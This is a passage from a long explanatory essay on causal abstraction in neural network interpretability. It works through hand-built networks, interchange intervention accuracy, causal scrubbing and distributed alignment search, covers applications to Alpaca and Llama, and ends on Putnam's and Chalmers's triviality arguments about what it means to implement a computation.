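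In 2021, Geiger, Lu and colleagues applied the theory to trained language networks that judged whether one sentence follows from another. The proposed algorithm worked out the logical relation between two sentences from the relations between their parts. There were too many possible assignments to test them all. A later theory by Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues drops probability and allows a wider class of interventions, which are needed when a variable is spread across many neurons.

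### A network that has B1

Geiger, Harding and Icard illustrate constructive abstraction with a small network built by hand for the hierarchical equality task. It has four inputs, two hidden layers of four units each, and one output:

h1 = ReLU(x1 − x2)
h2 = ReLU(x2 − x1)
h3 = ReLU(x3 − x4)
h4 = ReLU(x4 − x3)

g1 = ReLU(h1 + h2 − h3 − h4)
g2 = ReLU(h3 + h4 − h1 − h2)
g3 = ReLU(h1 + h2)
g4 = ReLU(h3 + h4)

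y = ReLU(g1 + g2 − 0.99·g3 − 0.99·g4)

Their paper gives the last two weights as +0.99, but the example works only if they are negative. With positive weights, two mismatched pairs would give an output of 1.98 and the wrong answer. The formula that Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues give for a larger version of the network subtracts the corresponding terms.

At most one of h1 and h2 is positive on any input, so their sum is the size of the difference between x1 and x2. Call it p, and call the difference between x3 and x4 q. Then g1 + g2 is the size of the difference between p and q, and the whole network reduces to

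y = ReLU(|p − q| − 0.99·(p + q))

The group for each Ak is the input xk. The group for B1 is h1 and h2, and the group for B2 is h3 and h4. B1 and B2 are each 1 when the two neurons in their group have equal values. The group for C is y, and C is 1 when y is 0. The second hidden layer is not assigned to any variable.

We can test B1 with an interchange intervention. We run the network on a base input, (1, 1, 0, 1), but overwrite h1 and h2 with the values they take on a source input, (1, 0, 0, 0).

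| Run | h1, h2 | h3, h4 | y | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base (1, 1, 0, 1) | 0, 0 | 0, 1 | 0.01 | 0 |
| Source (1, 0, 0, 0) | 1, 0 | 0, 0 | 0.01 | 0 |
| Base, with h1 and h2 from the source | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 0 | 1 |

In the algorithm, the base input gives B1 = 1 and B2 = 0, and the source input gives B1 = 0. Setting B1 to 0 in the base run makes B1 and B2 equal, so C becomes 1, as it does in the network. The answer is "no" on both inputs and becomes "yes" only after the swap, so the swap can't have worked by carrying over the source's answer.

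One successful swap does not establish the abstraction, but this network is small enough to check every case. The output depends on the two pairs only through p and q. With inputs of 0 and 1, each of these is 0 if its pair matches and 1 if it doesn't. If p and q are equal, y is 0 and the answer is "yes", and if they differ, y is 0.01 and the answer is "no". Copying hidden values from other inputs can only produce the same four combinations of p and q, so the network and the algorithm agree under every interchange intervention on B1, B2 or both.

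Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues checked their larger version by computer. Each input is four shapes, and each shape is a triangle, a square or a pentagon, so there are 81 possible inputs. Swapping one variable involves a base input and a source input, which gives 6,561 combinations. Swapping both variables from separate sources gives 531,441.

They also prove that every assignment of this kind amounts to three operations, which we can apply to the small network. First, we drop the second hidden layer, leaving y as a direct function of h1 to h4. Second, we merge h1 and h2 into a single variable with the values (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1), and do the same with h3 and h4. Third, we merge the values (1, 0) and (0, 1) into one value, "different". This discards which object was larger, which never affects the output. They compare merging values to an example from the philosopher Stephen Yablo, in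 which a bird has learned to peck at anything red. If it pecks at a crimson target, it would be misleading to say that crimson caused the peck, since the bird would have pecked at scarlet too.

### Networks with and without a group for B1

Under constructive abstraction, a network can lack a group for B1 even though it behaves exactly like a network that has one. Suppose a network runs the counting program described earlier, adding its four inputs in a single hidden unit s and answering "yes" when s is even. On both (1, 1, 0, 0) and (1, 0, 1, 0), s is 2, but the first pair matches only in (1, 1, 0, 0), so no map from s to B1 can be right for both. The inputs x1 and x2 do determine B1, but they already belong to the groups for A1 and A2, so this network has no group for B1.

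Suppose a network copies its four inputs into four hidden units and then adds up the copies. We can assign the copies of x1 and x2 to B1, and define B1 as 1 when they are equal. Swapping these two copies for those from another input changes the answer exactly as the algorithm predicts, because whether the total is even depends on the two copies only through whether they are equal. The algorithm is therefore a constructive abstraction of this network, even though the network never compares two objects before adding. The definition requires that the group determine B1 and affect the answer only through B1, so the network need not have computed B1 by the time the group has its values.

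### The match holds for a range of inputs

The claim that the hand-built network has B1 is true for inputs of 0 and 1 but false for real numbers in general, even though the network's formulas accept any real numbers. On the input (300, 0, 1, 0), neither pair matches, so the correct answer is "yes". Here p is 300 and q is 1, so y is 299 − 297.99 = 1.01 and the network's answer is "no". When neither pair matches, this error occurs whenever one difference is more than 199 times the other. Moving the weights closer to −1 raises this limit, but at exactly −1 the output is 0 on every input, so the answer is always "yes".

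The hidden units have a similar restriction. If we set both h1 and h2 to 1, they are equal, so the rule gives B1 = 1. But the network uses their sum, 2, as the difference between x1 and x2. If the second pair matches, y is 2 − 1.98 = 0.02, so the network outputs "no" where the algorithm outputs "yes". No input could produce this state, since x1 − x2 and x2 − x1 can't both be positive. Geiger, Harding and Icard exclude such cases by limiting constructive abstraction to hidden values that an actual input can produce.

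Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues use the same restriction to construct the π maps. For each input, they run both models and pair the activations in a group with the value of the corresponding high-level variable. If the same activations are ever paired with two different values, as happened with s in the counting network, the assignment fails immediately. Otherwise, the network and the algorithm agree about B1 in ordinary runs by construction, so the test is whether they still agree under interventions.

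### Measuring an imperfect match

A trained network will seldom match a simple algorithm exactly, so researchers need to measure how close it comes. *Approximate Causal Abstraction* (Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern, 2019) uses the largest distance between the end states of the two routes, across every permitted intervention in every situation. The algorithm is an approximate abstraction with error α if this distance is at most α, and an exact abstraction if it is zero.

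The worst case can be too strict a standard. Beckers and colleagues point out that when we set a room to 70°F, we do not consider a heater that superheats one corner and freezes the rest so that the average comes out right. They therefore offer a version that weights each low-level way of carrying out a high-level intervention by its probability. It averages over the low-level ways of setting the temperature to a given value, but still takes the worst result among the high-level interventions.

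Neural networks are usually scored by interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), the share of all interchange interventions after which the network's output, translated by π_C, equals the algorithm's. To estimate it, a researcher randomly draws many pairs of base and source, makes corresponding swaps in the network and the algorithm, and counts how often the two outputs agree. If every source is identical to its base, IIA is how often the network and the algorithm agree without any intervention.

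The hand-built network shows how a score between 0 and 1 can arise. Suppose a researcher wrongly assigns B1 to h1 alone and swaps only that unit, with all sixteen inputs equally likely as base and as source. The swap works when, for example, the source's first pair is (1, 0), because h1 then becomes 1 and the network registers a mismatch. But if the source's first pair is (0, 1), h1 becomes 0 and the network often fails to register the mismatch. The network agrees with the algorithm in 176 of the 256 combinations of base and source, which gives an IIA of 0.69.

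The network runs the algorithm perfectly, and the score is only 0.69 because the researcher has found half of the variable. Even 0.69 is less impressive than it looks, because swapping a unit that has no effect would score 0.5. The base and the source have the same value of B1 half the time, and the algorithm then predicts no change. If we keep only the combinations where it predicts a change, the score for h1 falls to 0.5 and the score for the useless unit falls to 0. For a similar reason, Geiger, Lu and colleagues concentrated on pairs of examples where the swap changes the output.

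A score below 1 shows that, for this assignment and these inputs, the algorithm is not an exact abstraction of the network, but it doesn't show that the network lacks the variable. The researcher may have picked the wrong neurons, or the variable may not have a separate group of neurons. In a network trained on the equality task, for example, Geiger and colleagues found B1 and B2 only after rotating the layer's activation space.

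The score an algorithm needs depends on what the researcher wants to use it for. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues suggest that safety may require a description that is perfectly faithful on some inputs, while a looser one is enough on others. A single average doesn't show which inputs the algorithm fails on. With an IIA of 0.95, it could fail on scattered, unrelated inputs or on every input of the kind that matters most.

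### Causal scrubbing

Causal scrubbing, which Chan and colleagues introduced in 2022, chooses its interventions by a different rule. It uses the algorithm to predict which swaps of activations should make no difference. If two inputs give B1 the same value, their activations for B1 should be interchangeable. Any activations that the algorithm treats as irrelevant should be interchangeable between any inputs. The method makes these swaps throughout the network, with randomly chosen sources, and measures how much of the original performance remains.

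In the hand-built network with the base (1, 1, 0, 1), it could take h1 and h2 from (0, 0, 1, 0), whose first pair also matches, and h3 and h4 from (1, 0, 1, 0), whose second pair also differs. That changes h3 and h4 from 0 and 1 to 1 and 0, but y stays at 0.01. An IIA test would also use sources with a different value of B1 and check that the answer changes as predicted.

Scrubbing disturbs the parts of the network that the algorithm leaves out, which an interchange intervention on B1 alone does not do. But Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues object that scrubbing never intervenes on the algorithm, so it doesn't establish that interventions on the algorithm correspond to interventions on the network. A good result shows that the algorithm includes enough information to preserve the behaviour, but it doesn't directly show what the network would do if B1 had the opposite value.

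### Testing the metrics on known systems

For most trained networks, nobody knows the true algorithm, so it is hard to tell whether a high score is accurate. *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (Méloux, Pimentel and colleagues, 2026) tests over thirty metrics on ten systems with agreed high-level descriptions. The systems include a gas of simulated particles that approximately obeys the gas laws, a population of predators and prey, several electronic circuits, and the MOS 6502, an early microprocessor. For each system, the paper uses a map between levels written by hand and adds versions in which the description no longer fits. A good metric should give a low error when the description is correct and a clearly higher error when it doesn't fit.

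Neither probing accuracy nor metrics that compare only outputs or statistical patterns did this reliably. Metrics based on causal abstraction did best overall, but caught different faults. Six further experiments each contained one deliberate fault that was invisible in ordinary runs or appeared only under particular interventions. IIA detected two of these faults. Méloux and colleagues explain that IIA checks only the output, so intermediate variables can violate the abstraction even when the score is perfect.

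Their own metric, the causal abstraction error (CAE), detected all six faults. It intervenes on several variables at once and measures the average disagreement between the two levels. It also writes random values into unassigned variables, the low-level variables that correspond to nothing in the high-level model, and counts any effect on the result as an error. Without this step, it missed two faults. In one of them, the description had left out an influence from an unassigned variable.

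Applied literally, the last step would make the test reject a textbook case of constructive abstraction, the hand-built equality network. The network's whole second hidden layer is left over, but it carries the signal from B1 and B2 to the output. If we set g1 to 5 on an input where both pairs match, y becomes 5 and the answer changes from "yes" to "no". A researcher could avoid this by adding the second layer to the group for C, so the result depends on whether "left over" means that the variables are irrelevant or only that the algorithm doesn't mention them.

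Méloux and colleagues also measured how many interventions it takes to expose a wrong description. About 30 were enough for most systems, but rare errors took more. They took a program that ranks the items of a list, compiled it into the weights of a transformer, and paired it with a description that was wrong only when the first item was the smallest. This case is rarer in longer lists, and the number of interventions needed grew in proportion to the list's length. If a description fails on one intervention in a hundred, a researcher needs about 300 random interventions for a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one failure. A perfect IIA on a few dozen swaps is therefore weak evidence that the match is exact.

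The benchmark gives good reason not to rely on IIA alone, but it is weaker evidence that CAE can be trusted on trained networks. The same researchers designed the metric and the faults it had to detect, and the only neural networks they tested were transformers compiled from known programs. Every system also has a constructive abstraction that the researchers could write down in advance. CAE scores a map that someone has already chosen, and Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that a contrived map could still pass if it were complex enough.

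## What if the variable is spread across many neurons?

Constructive abstraction requires a separate group of neurons for B1, but trained networks rarely provide one. Training only has to make the outputs right, so it doesn't dictate where intermediate results are stored. Each layer computes weighted sums of its inputs, so it can use a variable stored as a weighted sum of fifty neurons about as easily as one stored in a single neuron. According to Geiger, Harding and Icard, a key lesson of research in the 1980s was that trained networks tend to store information in overlapping patterns. In such a distributed encoding, each variable is spread across many neurons, each of which helps encode many variables.

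Some researchers now dispute the claim about single neurons. The best-known neuron that mixes concepts, in an early image-recognition network, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata blamed such mixtures on flaws in the design of early networks and on weak tools, and argued that people can now understand most neurons in current models. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that describing a language model's computation in terms of neurons is as sparse as describing it in terms of the features that researchers extract with separate tools. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked at what each neuron adds to a model's output, and found a neuron adding two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 per cent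 or fewer of the cases they sampled. One neuron seems to mix concepts because it responds to both a question about a password-cracking tool and one about a Gospel, but it adds the name "John" in both cases.

A variable may need many neurons even if each neuron has one clear meaning. Shone and Dunlap also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) used a test from *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) to measure how many neurons each of 23 open models must keep on each token to leave its predictions almost unchanged. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9 per cent in the smallest model to 21.5 per cent in the largest, but the number needed rose about twentyfold. So a network could have perfectly readable neurons and no separate group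 of neurons for B1.

### Turning the axes

The two-unit "and" network from the first section has a distributed encoding small enough to work through by hand. The algorithm proposed for it has a variable V1 that copies x1, a variable V2 that copies x2, and an output that is true if both are 1. Suppose a researcher assigns V1 to h1 and V2 to h2, then takes (0, 1) as the base and (1, 1) as the source. In the algorithm, the swap changes V1 from 0 to 1, so the answer becomes "true". In the network, the swap changes h1 from −0.34 to 0.60 and leaves h2 at 0.94. The output is −0.26, so the answer stays "false".

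The swap fails because it leaves out the 0.34 that x1 also contributes to h2. The other fifteen combinations of base and source happen to give the right answer, so this assignment has an IIA of 0.94 even though h1 isn't V1.

Now we can describe the same two activations by two different numbers:

y1 = 0.94·h1 + 0.34·h2
y2 = −0.34·h1 + 0.94·h2

| Input | h1, h2 | y1, y2 |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
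| (0, 1) | −0.34, 0.94 | 0, 1 |
| (1, 0) | 0.94, 0.34 | 1, 0 |
| (1, 1) | 0.60, 1.28 | 1, 1 |

A weighted sum of the two neurons is exactly x1, although neither neuron is x1 by itself. If we plot h1 and h2 as a point, y1 and y2 are that point's coordinates after we turn the axes by 20 degrees. To repeat the failed test, we replace the base's y1 with the source's, which gives y1 = 1 and y2 = 1, and turn the axes back. Both neurons change, to 0.60 and 1.28, and the output is 0.08, so the answer is "true". With these coordinates, all sixteen combinations agree with the algorithm.

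A translation is a one-to-one re-description of a model's variables, so we can always recover the original values. Geiger, Harding and Icard call an algorithm an abstraction-under-translation of a network if we can first translate the network's variables and then group the new variables as constructive abstraction requires. They hold that a system implements an algorithm only if the algorithm is an abstraction-under-translation of the system, a principle they call "no computation without abstraction". This condition is necessary, but meeting it does not by itself show that a system implements the algorithm.

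Translation also changes what an intervention involves. To set y1 to 1 and leave y2 alone, we must set h1 to 0.94 − 0.34·y2 and h2 to 0.34 + 0.94·y2, where y2 comes from the ordinary run. Each neuron therefore gets a new function that still depends on the input, rather than a fixed value.

### Distributed alignment search

In a layer of thousands of neurons, nobody can find the right rotation by inspection. In the paper that contains the "and" network, Geiger and colleagues introduced distributed alignment search (DAS), which searches for the rotation using gradient descent, the method of small corrections also used to train networks.

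1. The researcher chooses an algorithm, a layer of the trained network, and the number of dimensions to give each variable, say eight for B1 and eight for B2.
2. An orthogonal matrix R, which starts out arbitrary, turns the layer's activation vector h into new coordinates z = Rh. The first eight coordinates belong to B1, the next eight to B2, and any others to neither.
3. The network runs on a base and a source input, and R rotates both activation vectors.
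4. The source's eight coordinates for B1 replace the base's. The inverse of R turns the result back into ordinary activations, and the rest of the network runs on them.
5. The algorithm undergoes the same swap of B1, and its answer becomes the target.
6. The procedure measures how far the network's output is from the target, changes R slightly to reduce the error, and repeats with new pairs of inputs.

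An orthogonal matrix can rotate or reflect a space but cannot stretch it, so the coordinates for B1 and B2 stay at right angles and swapping one leaves the other unchanged. The search changes only R, while the network's weights, the algorithm, the layer, the number of dimensions and the interpretation of the network's inputs and outputs stay fixed. Using DAS doesn't require knowing in advance which activations mean "the first pair matches", because the source run supplies them. A non-linear map could replace R, but Geiger and colleagues considered one hard to find in practice.

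Researchers have to guess how many dimensions the variable occupies, so they usually try several sizes. *Emergent Symbol-like Number Variables in Artificial Neural Networks* (2025) describes running a separate search for each size, keeping the best result, and scoring it on interventions that the search did not use. Scoring on new interventions matters because DAS looks for the rotation with the highest IIA, and it can fit patterns that occur only by chance in its training pairs.

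Researchers read a high IIA as evidence that the network implements the algorithm. IIA compares only the final outputs, so *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) goes too far in saying that a perfect IIA for every variable indicates that all possible interventions have the same effect in both models. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023) are more cautious in *Interpretability at Scale*, where they say that an IIA of 100 per cent identifies a correct causal structure, though perhaps not the only one, and that a low IIA may mean only that nobody thought of the right algorithm.

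### The equality task again

Geiger and colleagues trained a network with three hidden layers on the hierarchical equality task, and it solved the task even for random vectors that were not in its training data. They searched each layer for B1 and B2 together. To test whether the rotation was necessary, they also tried blocks of adjacent neurons, and the assignment to individual neurons closest to the learned rotation. Always predicting the same answer would score about 0.5.

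| Best IIA for B1 and B2 | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAS | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.53 |
| Blocks of adjacent neurons | 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.52 |
| Neurons closest to the rotation | 0.73 | 0.56 | 0.48 |

In a first layer of 16 neurons, one dimension per variable gave a score of 0.88, two gave 0.97 and eight gave 1.00. Scores were much lower in the later layers, as expected if the network had combined the two comparisons by then. All these scores are the best of three runs, measured on the data used for the search.

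The failure to find B1 and B2 in separate neurons is weaker evidence than the success with rotations, because Geiger and colleagues tested only a few dozen blocks of neurons. Some scattered group might have done better. There are about 600 million ways to choose 16 of a layer's 32 neurons, and the team estimated that trying them all would take about 19 years, while DAS took about eight minutes.

A perfect score also does not establish what the coordinates for B1 contain. As in the previous section's network that copies its inputs, a group of neurons can pass every test for B1 while storing only two objects that the network has not yet compared. Geiger and colleagues checked for this by searching inside the coordinates already found for B1 for the identity of the first object. This second search scored 0.51, no better than chance, so the coordinates apparently held the relation but not the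 object's identity.

The same check gave a different result for BERT, a language model that Geiger and colleagues had trained further to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The two sentences differed in one word, as in "someone in a taxi" and "someone in a car". DAS found a variable for whether the first word implies the second, with an IIA of 1.00. But a search within that variable's coordinates recovered the identity of a single word with an IIA of up to 0.98. They concluded that the supposed relation was a "data structure" holding the two words side by side.

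In untrained networks that answered the equality task at chance, DAS achieved nothing when the network was small. The IIA rose when the hidden layer was orders of magnitude larger than the sixteen-number input, because a large random network has many accidental effects for DAS to search through.

### Comparing prices in Alpaca

In 2023, Wu and colleagues applied DAS to Alpaca, a general-purpose language model with 7 billion parameters. Alpaca is a version of Meta's LLaMA trained to follow instructions. They told it to say yes only if an item cost between, for example, 1.30 and 8.55 dollars, and then gave it a price. Alpaca answered correctly 85 per cent of the time. They proposed four algorithms that would each solve the task perfectly.

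| Internal variable | Best IIA | IIA with a random rotation |
|---|---|---|
| Is the price above the lower limit? | 0.90 | about 0.50 |
| Is it above the lower limit? Is it below the upper limit? | 0.86 | about 0.50 |
| The midpoint between the limits | 0.70 | about 0.60 |
| The two limits, stored as one interval | 0.72 | about 0.60 |

Two made-up prompts show what the second algorithm predicts. In the first, the price is 9.50 and the limits are 1.30 and 8.55. The price is above the lower limit but not below the upper one, so the answer is "no". In the second, the price is 1.00 and the limits are 2.00 and 7.00. The price is below the upper limit but not above the lower one, so the answer is also "no". If we copy the result of the upper-limit check from the second run into the first, both conditions hold and the answer should change to "yes".

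The algorithms never make mistakes but Alpaca does, so 0.86 is about as high a score as we could expect. The first algorithm's higher score isn't evidence against the second, because the two are the same except that the first combines the check of the upper limit with the last step. The two rejected algorithms scored 0.70 and 0.72, which would seem good without the random rotations for comparison.

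Wu and colleagues developed Boundless DAS, a version in which the search also learns the number of dimensions. In the successful runs, each variable took up 5 to 10 per cent of the layer's dimensions. The rotation matrix alone had 16.8 million entries, which still left the search very flexible, so they tested whether its results carried over to new prompts. They learned a rotation for the first algorithm with limits of 5.49 and 8.49, then used it unchanged with limits of 2.51 and 5.51. The best IIA was 0.94 before the change and 0.95 after. The two ranges barely overlap, so the rotation can't have picked out particular prices. A rotation for the second algorithm also kept working when irrelevant text preceded the instruction and when the answers were "True" and "False" instead of "Yes" and "No", with a best IIA of 0.83 in both cases.

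An untrained network of the same size showed why such tests are needed. Boundless DAS reached an IIA of up to 69 per cent in the network's first layer, but always giving the most common answer would have scored 66 per cent. The method could also find directions that made the network output "dog" or "give". On the tests with new prompts, the untrained network's IIA fell to zero. The transfer results are therefore better evidence than the original scores for the two variables in Alpaca.

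### Adding months in Llama

*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) used DAS to find variables in the language model Llama-3.1-8B, then examined what those variables were made of. It tested the model on questions such as "What month is six months after August?" Earlier work had found that language models arrange the months in a circle in their activation space, so the model might answer by moving six places around the circle. It might instead add 6 and 8, because August is the eighth month, and then convert 14 to February.

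Feucht and colleagues searched for three variables at the last token of the question: the starting month, the number of months to add and the resulting month. If the starting month from "six months after October" is copied into a run on "two months after April", the model should answer "December". Such swaps worked almost every time just before the neurons of layer 18. Just after them, the IIA for the starting month was about 80 points lower, and the resulting month could be swapped instead. The model apparently combines the starting month and the number at that point.

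Either guess could explain those scores, since both have the same three variables. To tell the guesses apart, Feucht and colleagues copied activations between different tasks, using the coordinates that DAS had found. After a swap from "6+8=" into a question about months, the model tended to answer "February", and such swaps worked about as often as the model answered ordinary month questions correctly. A swap from "six months after August" into a sum made it answer 14. Questions whose totals were 3 and 15 both have the answer March, but swapping from them into sums led to different numbers, whereas a position on a circle of twelve months would be the same for both totals.

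The swaps into sums worked in just over 60 per cent of cases, counting answers exactly 100 too high, such as 114 for 14. On longer questions that the model got wrong, such as "twenty months after October", the swap still produced the correct total 63 per cent of the time. In those cases the model had added correctly, and the error came from failing to turn the total, 30 in this example, into a month.

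Feucht and colleagues then looked for the neurons in layer 18 that contribute most to the coordinates for the result, and found 28, about 0.2 per cent of the neurons in that layer. Setting them to zero cut the model's accuracy on ordinary sums from 95 to 24 per cent, while setting all the others in the layer to zero cut it only to 86 per cent. Each of the 28 responds to the total in a cycle that repeats every 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 or 100 numbers. A cycle of 10 follows the last digit, for example, and a cycle of 2 separates odd from even. Together the 28 neurons determine the total, though no single one holds it. Setting the two neurons for odd and even to zero shifted the model's predictions towards neighbouring numbers of the wrong parity.

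This is a fuller account than an IIA alone could give, but it covers only one model and only questions that count forwards. Feucht and colleagues did not work out how the later layers convert 14 into February.

### Does circuit M* have B1?

The translations so far have all been rotations, or parts of one. The definition permits any one-to-one re-description, and Geiger, Harding and Icard use a small circuit, M*, to show how much that allows. It does the hierarchical equality task with two internal variables:

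- D1 is 1 if A1 matches A2, and 0 otherwise.
- D2 is the final answer, which M* computes in one step from all four inputs.

The output C copies D2. D1 has no effect on anything, and we could delete it without changing a single answer.

Now we translate D1 and D2 into two new variables. Let B1 be D1, and let B2 be 1 if D1 and D2 have the same value. The translation is one-to-one because B1 and B2 together determine D2. In an ordinary run, B2 is 1 exactly when A3 matches A4, because D2 gives the final answer. If the first pair matches, D1 is 1, and the answer is "yes" exactly when the second pair matches. If the first pair differs, D1 is 0, and the answer is "no" exactly when the second pair matches. In both cases, D1 and D2 agree exactly when the second pair matches. C is 1 when B1 equals B2, so the translated circuit is the original algorithm, including all its variables.

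The interventions also match, but they are strange. To set B1 to 1, we fix D1 at 1 and replace D2's function with "A3 matches A4". (The paper mistakenly describes this edit as setting B1 to 0.) To set B1 to 0, we fix D1 at 0 and make D2 compute the opposite, "A3 does not match A4". The input 1, 1, 0, 1 shows the difference between this and changing only D1.

| Run on (1, 1, 0, 1) | D1 | D2 | B1 | B2 | C |
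|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary run | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| D1 alone set to 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| B1 set to 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Setting B1 to 0 changes the answer to "yes", as the algorithm predicts. Changing D1 alone is useless because, in the translated description, it changes both B1 and B2, and the two changes cancel.

The obvious objection is that M* does not use the comparison of A1 with A2 to reach its answer. Only D1 stores the result of that comparison, and D1 has no effect on the answer. When we "set B1", the answer changes only because we replace D2's function with one we supplied ourselves. Geiger, Harding and Icard concede that if a child solved the task as M* does, we might not want to explain the child's success by saying that the child represents whether two faces have the same expression.

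They nevertheless lean towards saying that M* implements the algorithm. With the translated interventions, someone can correctly answer every "what if" question about B1 and control B1 without disturbing B2. If a causal explanation only has to make that possible, M* provides one. They think the contrary intuition comes from expecting an explanation to also predict what a system will do in cases nobody has tried.

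The translation also works in reverse, so we can re-describe the original algorithm as M*, with an idle D1. If a one-to-one re-description were enough to show which variables a system really has, the original algorithm would have a variable that does nothing, and M* would have one that does something. To say that only one of these descriptions is right, we need a reason to prefer some variables over others before we translate. The wiring might provide that reason. M* treats D2 as a single step, but a device that fits this description could compute D2 by comparing the pairs inside that step or by looking up the answer in a table with sixteen rows. The first device would have something other than D1 that does B1's job.

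Restricting the translations would also settle the case. Suppose D1 and D2 are two neurons that hold 0 or 1, and C is 1 when D2 is above some threshold. After any rotation, the value of D2 in a swapped run is the sum of one number from the coordinate for B1 and another from the coordinate for B2. The algorithm requires this sum to be above the threshold when B1 and B2 are equal, and not above it when they differ. But the two sums for equal values have the same total as the two sums for unequal values, so the first two can't both be above the threshold while the other two are not. B1 therefore can't be found in M* with any rotation, and DAS would give a score below 1. A researcher who allows only rotations will conclude that M* lacks B1, while one who allows every one-to-one translation will conclude that M* has it.

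## Can every network be read as running every algorithm?

A researcher who allows every one-to-one translation must accept that M* has B1. Allowing every such translation also has much larger consequences. Philosophers encountered an early version of them when they asked what it takes for a physical object to run a program.

### Putnam's rock and Searle's wall

Many cognitive scientists believe that a brain thinks because it runs the right kind of program, and that anything else running that program would think too. The simplest account of "running" requires only a mapping from the object's physical states to the program's states, such that whenever the program goes from one state to the next, the object goes between the corresponding physical states. *Computation in Context* (2024) notes that this account fits a wide range of computational models, but that many philosophers consider it untenable.

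Hilary Putnam claimed to prove, in an appendix to his 1988 book *Representation and Reality*, that every ordinary open system, meaning one exposed to outside influences, runs every finite automaton. A finite automaton is a machine with a limited number of states and a rule for which state follows which.

Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, reconstructs Putnam's argument that a system such as a rock runs every finite automaton without inputs. One such automaton alternates between two states, so over the seven minutes from 12:00 to 12:07 it goes through A, B, A, B, A, B, A. Putnam assumes that the rock's complete physical state never repeats, because radiation from natural clocks keeps reaching it. The states of the first minute, s1, therefore don't overlap with those of the second minute, s2, and so on up to s7. If we define a as being in s1, s3, s5 or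 s7, and b as being in s2, s4 or s6, the rock goes through a, b, a, b, a, b, a. If a stands for A and b for B, the rock has run the automaton. For any other automaton without inputs, we work out which states it would go through and label the minutes to match.

John Searle made a similar claim in 1990 with much less detail. He said that the wall behind him was running WordStar, an early word processor, because "there is some pattern of molecule movements" with the same structure as the program (quoted by IEET, a think tank on emerging technology). By the same reasoning, a big enough wall would run every program, including any that the brain runs. Searle concluded that what an object computes depends on how an observer interprets it.

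In Putnam's argument, the rock supplies only a series of distinct states. Someone must work out the automaton's sequence before they can match a label to each minute, so the labelling contains the whole computation. The forum post *Refuting Searle's wall, Putnam's rock, and Johnson's popcorn* also objects to such arguments on grounds of computational complexity, the study of how much work a computation takes.

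### Chalmers's reply

Chalmers replies that running a program involves more than going through the right sequence once. He does not rely on the more obvious objection that a and b are arbitrary groupings of physical states, because there seems to be no objective line between natural and arbitrary states.

If the rock had been slightly warmer at 12:03, it might have entered a state with no label. The automaton may also have a rule, such as "C leads to D", that is not used in this run. Putnam's mapping assigns no physical state to C, so nothing in the rock corresponds to that rule. The mapping captures only a trace, the list of states the automaton visits in one run. To implement the automaton, the rock must satisfy every rule, including in circumstances that never arise.

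Chalmers then shows that the argument is easy to repair. Suppose the object contains a clock, which reliably goes through a series of states whatever happens around it, and a dial, which stays in whatever position someone puts it. With the dial at 1, we label the clock's states as Putnam did. If the automaton's state C never comes up, we label the first clock state with the dial at 2 as C, the next as D, and so on. If the dial had been at 2, the object would have gone from C to D. Any object with a clock and a dial therefore implements every automaton without inputs, and Chalmers thinks that most physical systems have both. Chalmers concludes that such automata are too simple to describe a mind, since their behaviour can never branch without inputs.

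Putnam acknowledged that a rock lacks the inputs and outputs of a chess program, but he argued that any system with the right outputs for its inputs implements every automaton with that behaviour. If so, two systems that behave alike can't differ in the programs they run. Chalmers finds the proof faulty, but the conclusion still holds for any system that also has a dial and an input memory, which is a part that enters a different state for every possible series of inputs.

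For example, one machine outputs 0 whatever number it receives. Another tests whether the number is prime, then outputs 0 either way. If we attach a dial and a record of past inputs to the first machine, the record determines which state the prime-tester would be in at every moment. We can label the first machine's states to match, and every "what if" statement about the prime-tester is then true of the first machine. Chalmers finds this counterintuitive but accepts that it follows from the definition.

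The remedy is to require each state to have separate components, as in what Chalmers calls a combinatorial-state automaton. Each component must correspond to a separate region of the physical system, and the rules must hold for every combination of component values. This is close to constructive abstraction, which also uses separate groups of neurons and interventions on each group. Giving each component its own memory of the inputs is no longer enough to implement the automaton. If we change one component by hand, the others should respond as the rules require, but they can't because their memories record only the inputs, not the change.

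One kind of false implementation is still not ruled out, in which each component records the complete previous state of every component. With three components, the records triple in length at every step, so after 100 steps they are about 5 × 10^47 times as long as at the start. No physical system could do this for long. Chalmers still thinks such a system would not really implement the automaton. He suggests requiring a uniform mechanism behind each rule, but leaves the details open.

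Bishop (2002), in *Counterfactuals cannot count*, defends the weaker claim that, over a finite stretch of time, every open system implements the trace of an automaton running a program. That claim doesn't threaten B1, because saying that a network has B1 means saying what would happen under interventions, and a trace doesn't determine that. Shagrir (2012), in *Computation, implementation, cognition*, argues that even the stricter theories are consistent with a weaker form of the problem. *Triviality Arguments Reconsidered* lists twelve responses to the triviality arguments, dating from 1981 to 2015 and including one by Peter Godfrey-Smith in 2009. It observes that the responses generally accept that a bare mapping is too weak and add constraints.

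Chalmers also warned that if an arbitrary mapping of the whole system may determine each component's value, we lose the sense that the system works through the interaction of independent parts. A translation of a layer allows this kind of mapping because each new coordinate may depend on every neuron in the layer, even though we can still set the coordinates one at a time.

### The theorem

In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter and colleagues proved a result of this kind for neural networks. The connection to Putnam comes from Geiger, Harding and Icard, who described the result as an even stronger triviality argument.

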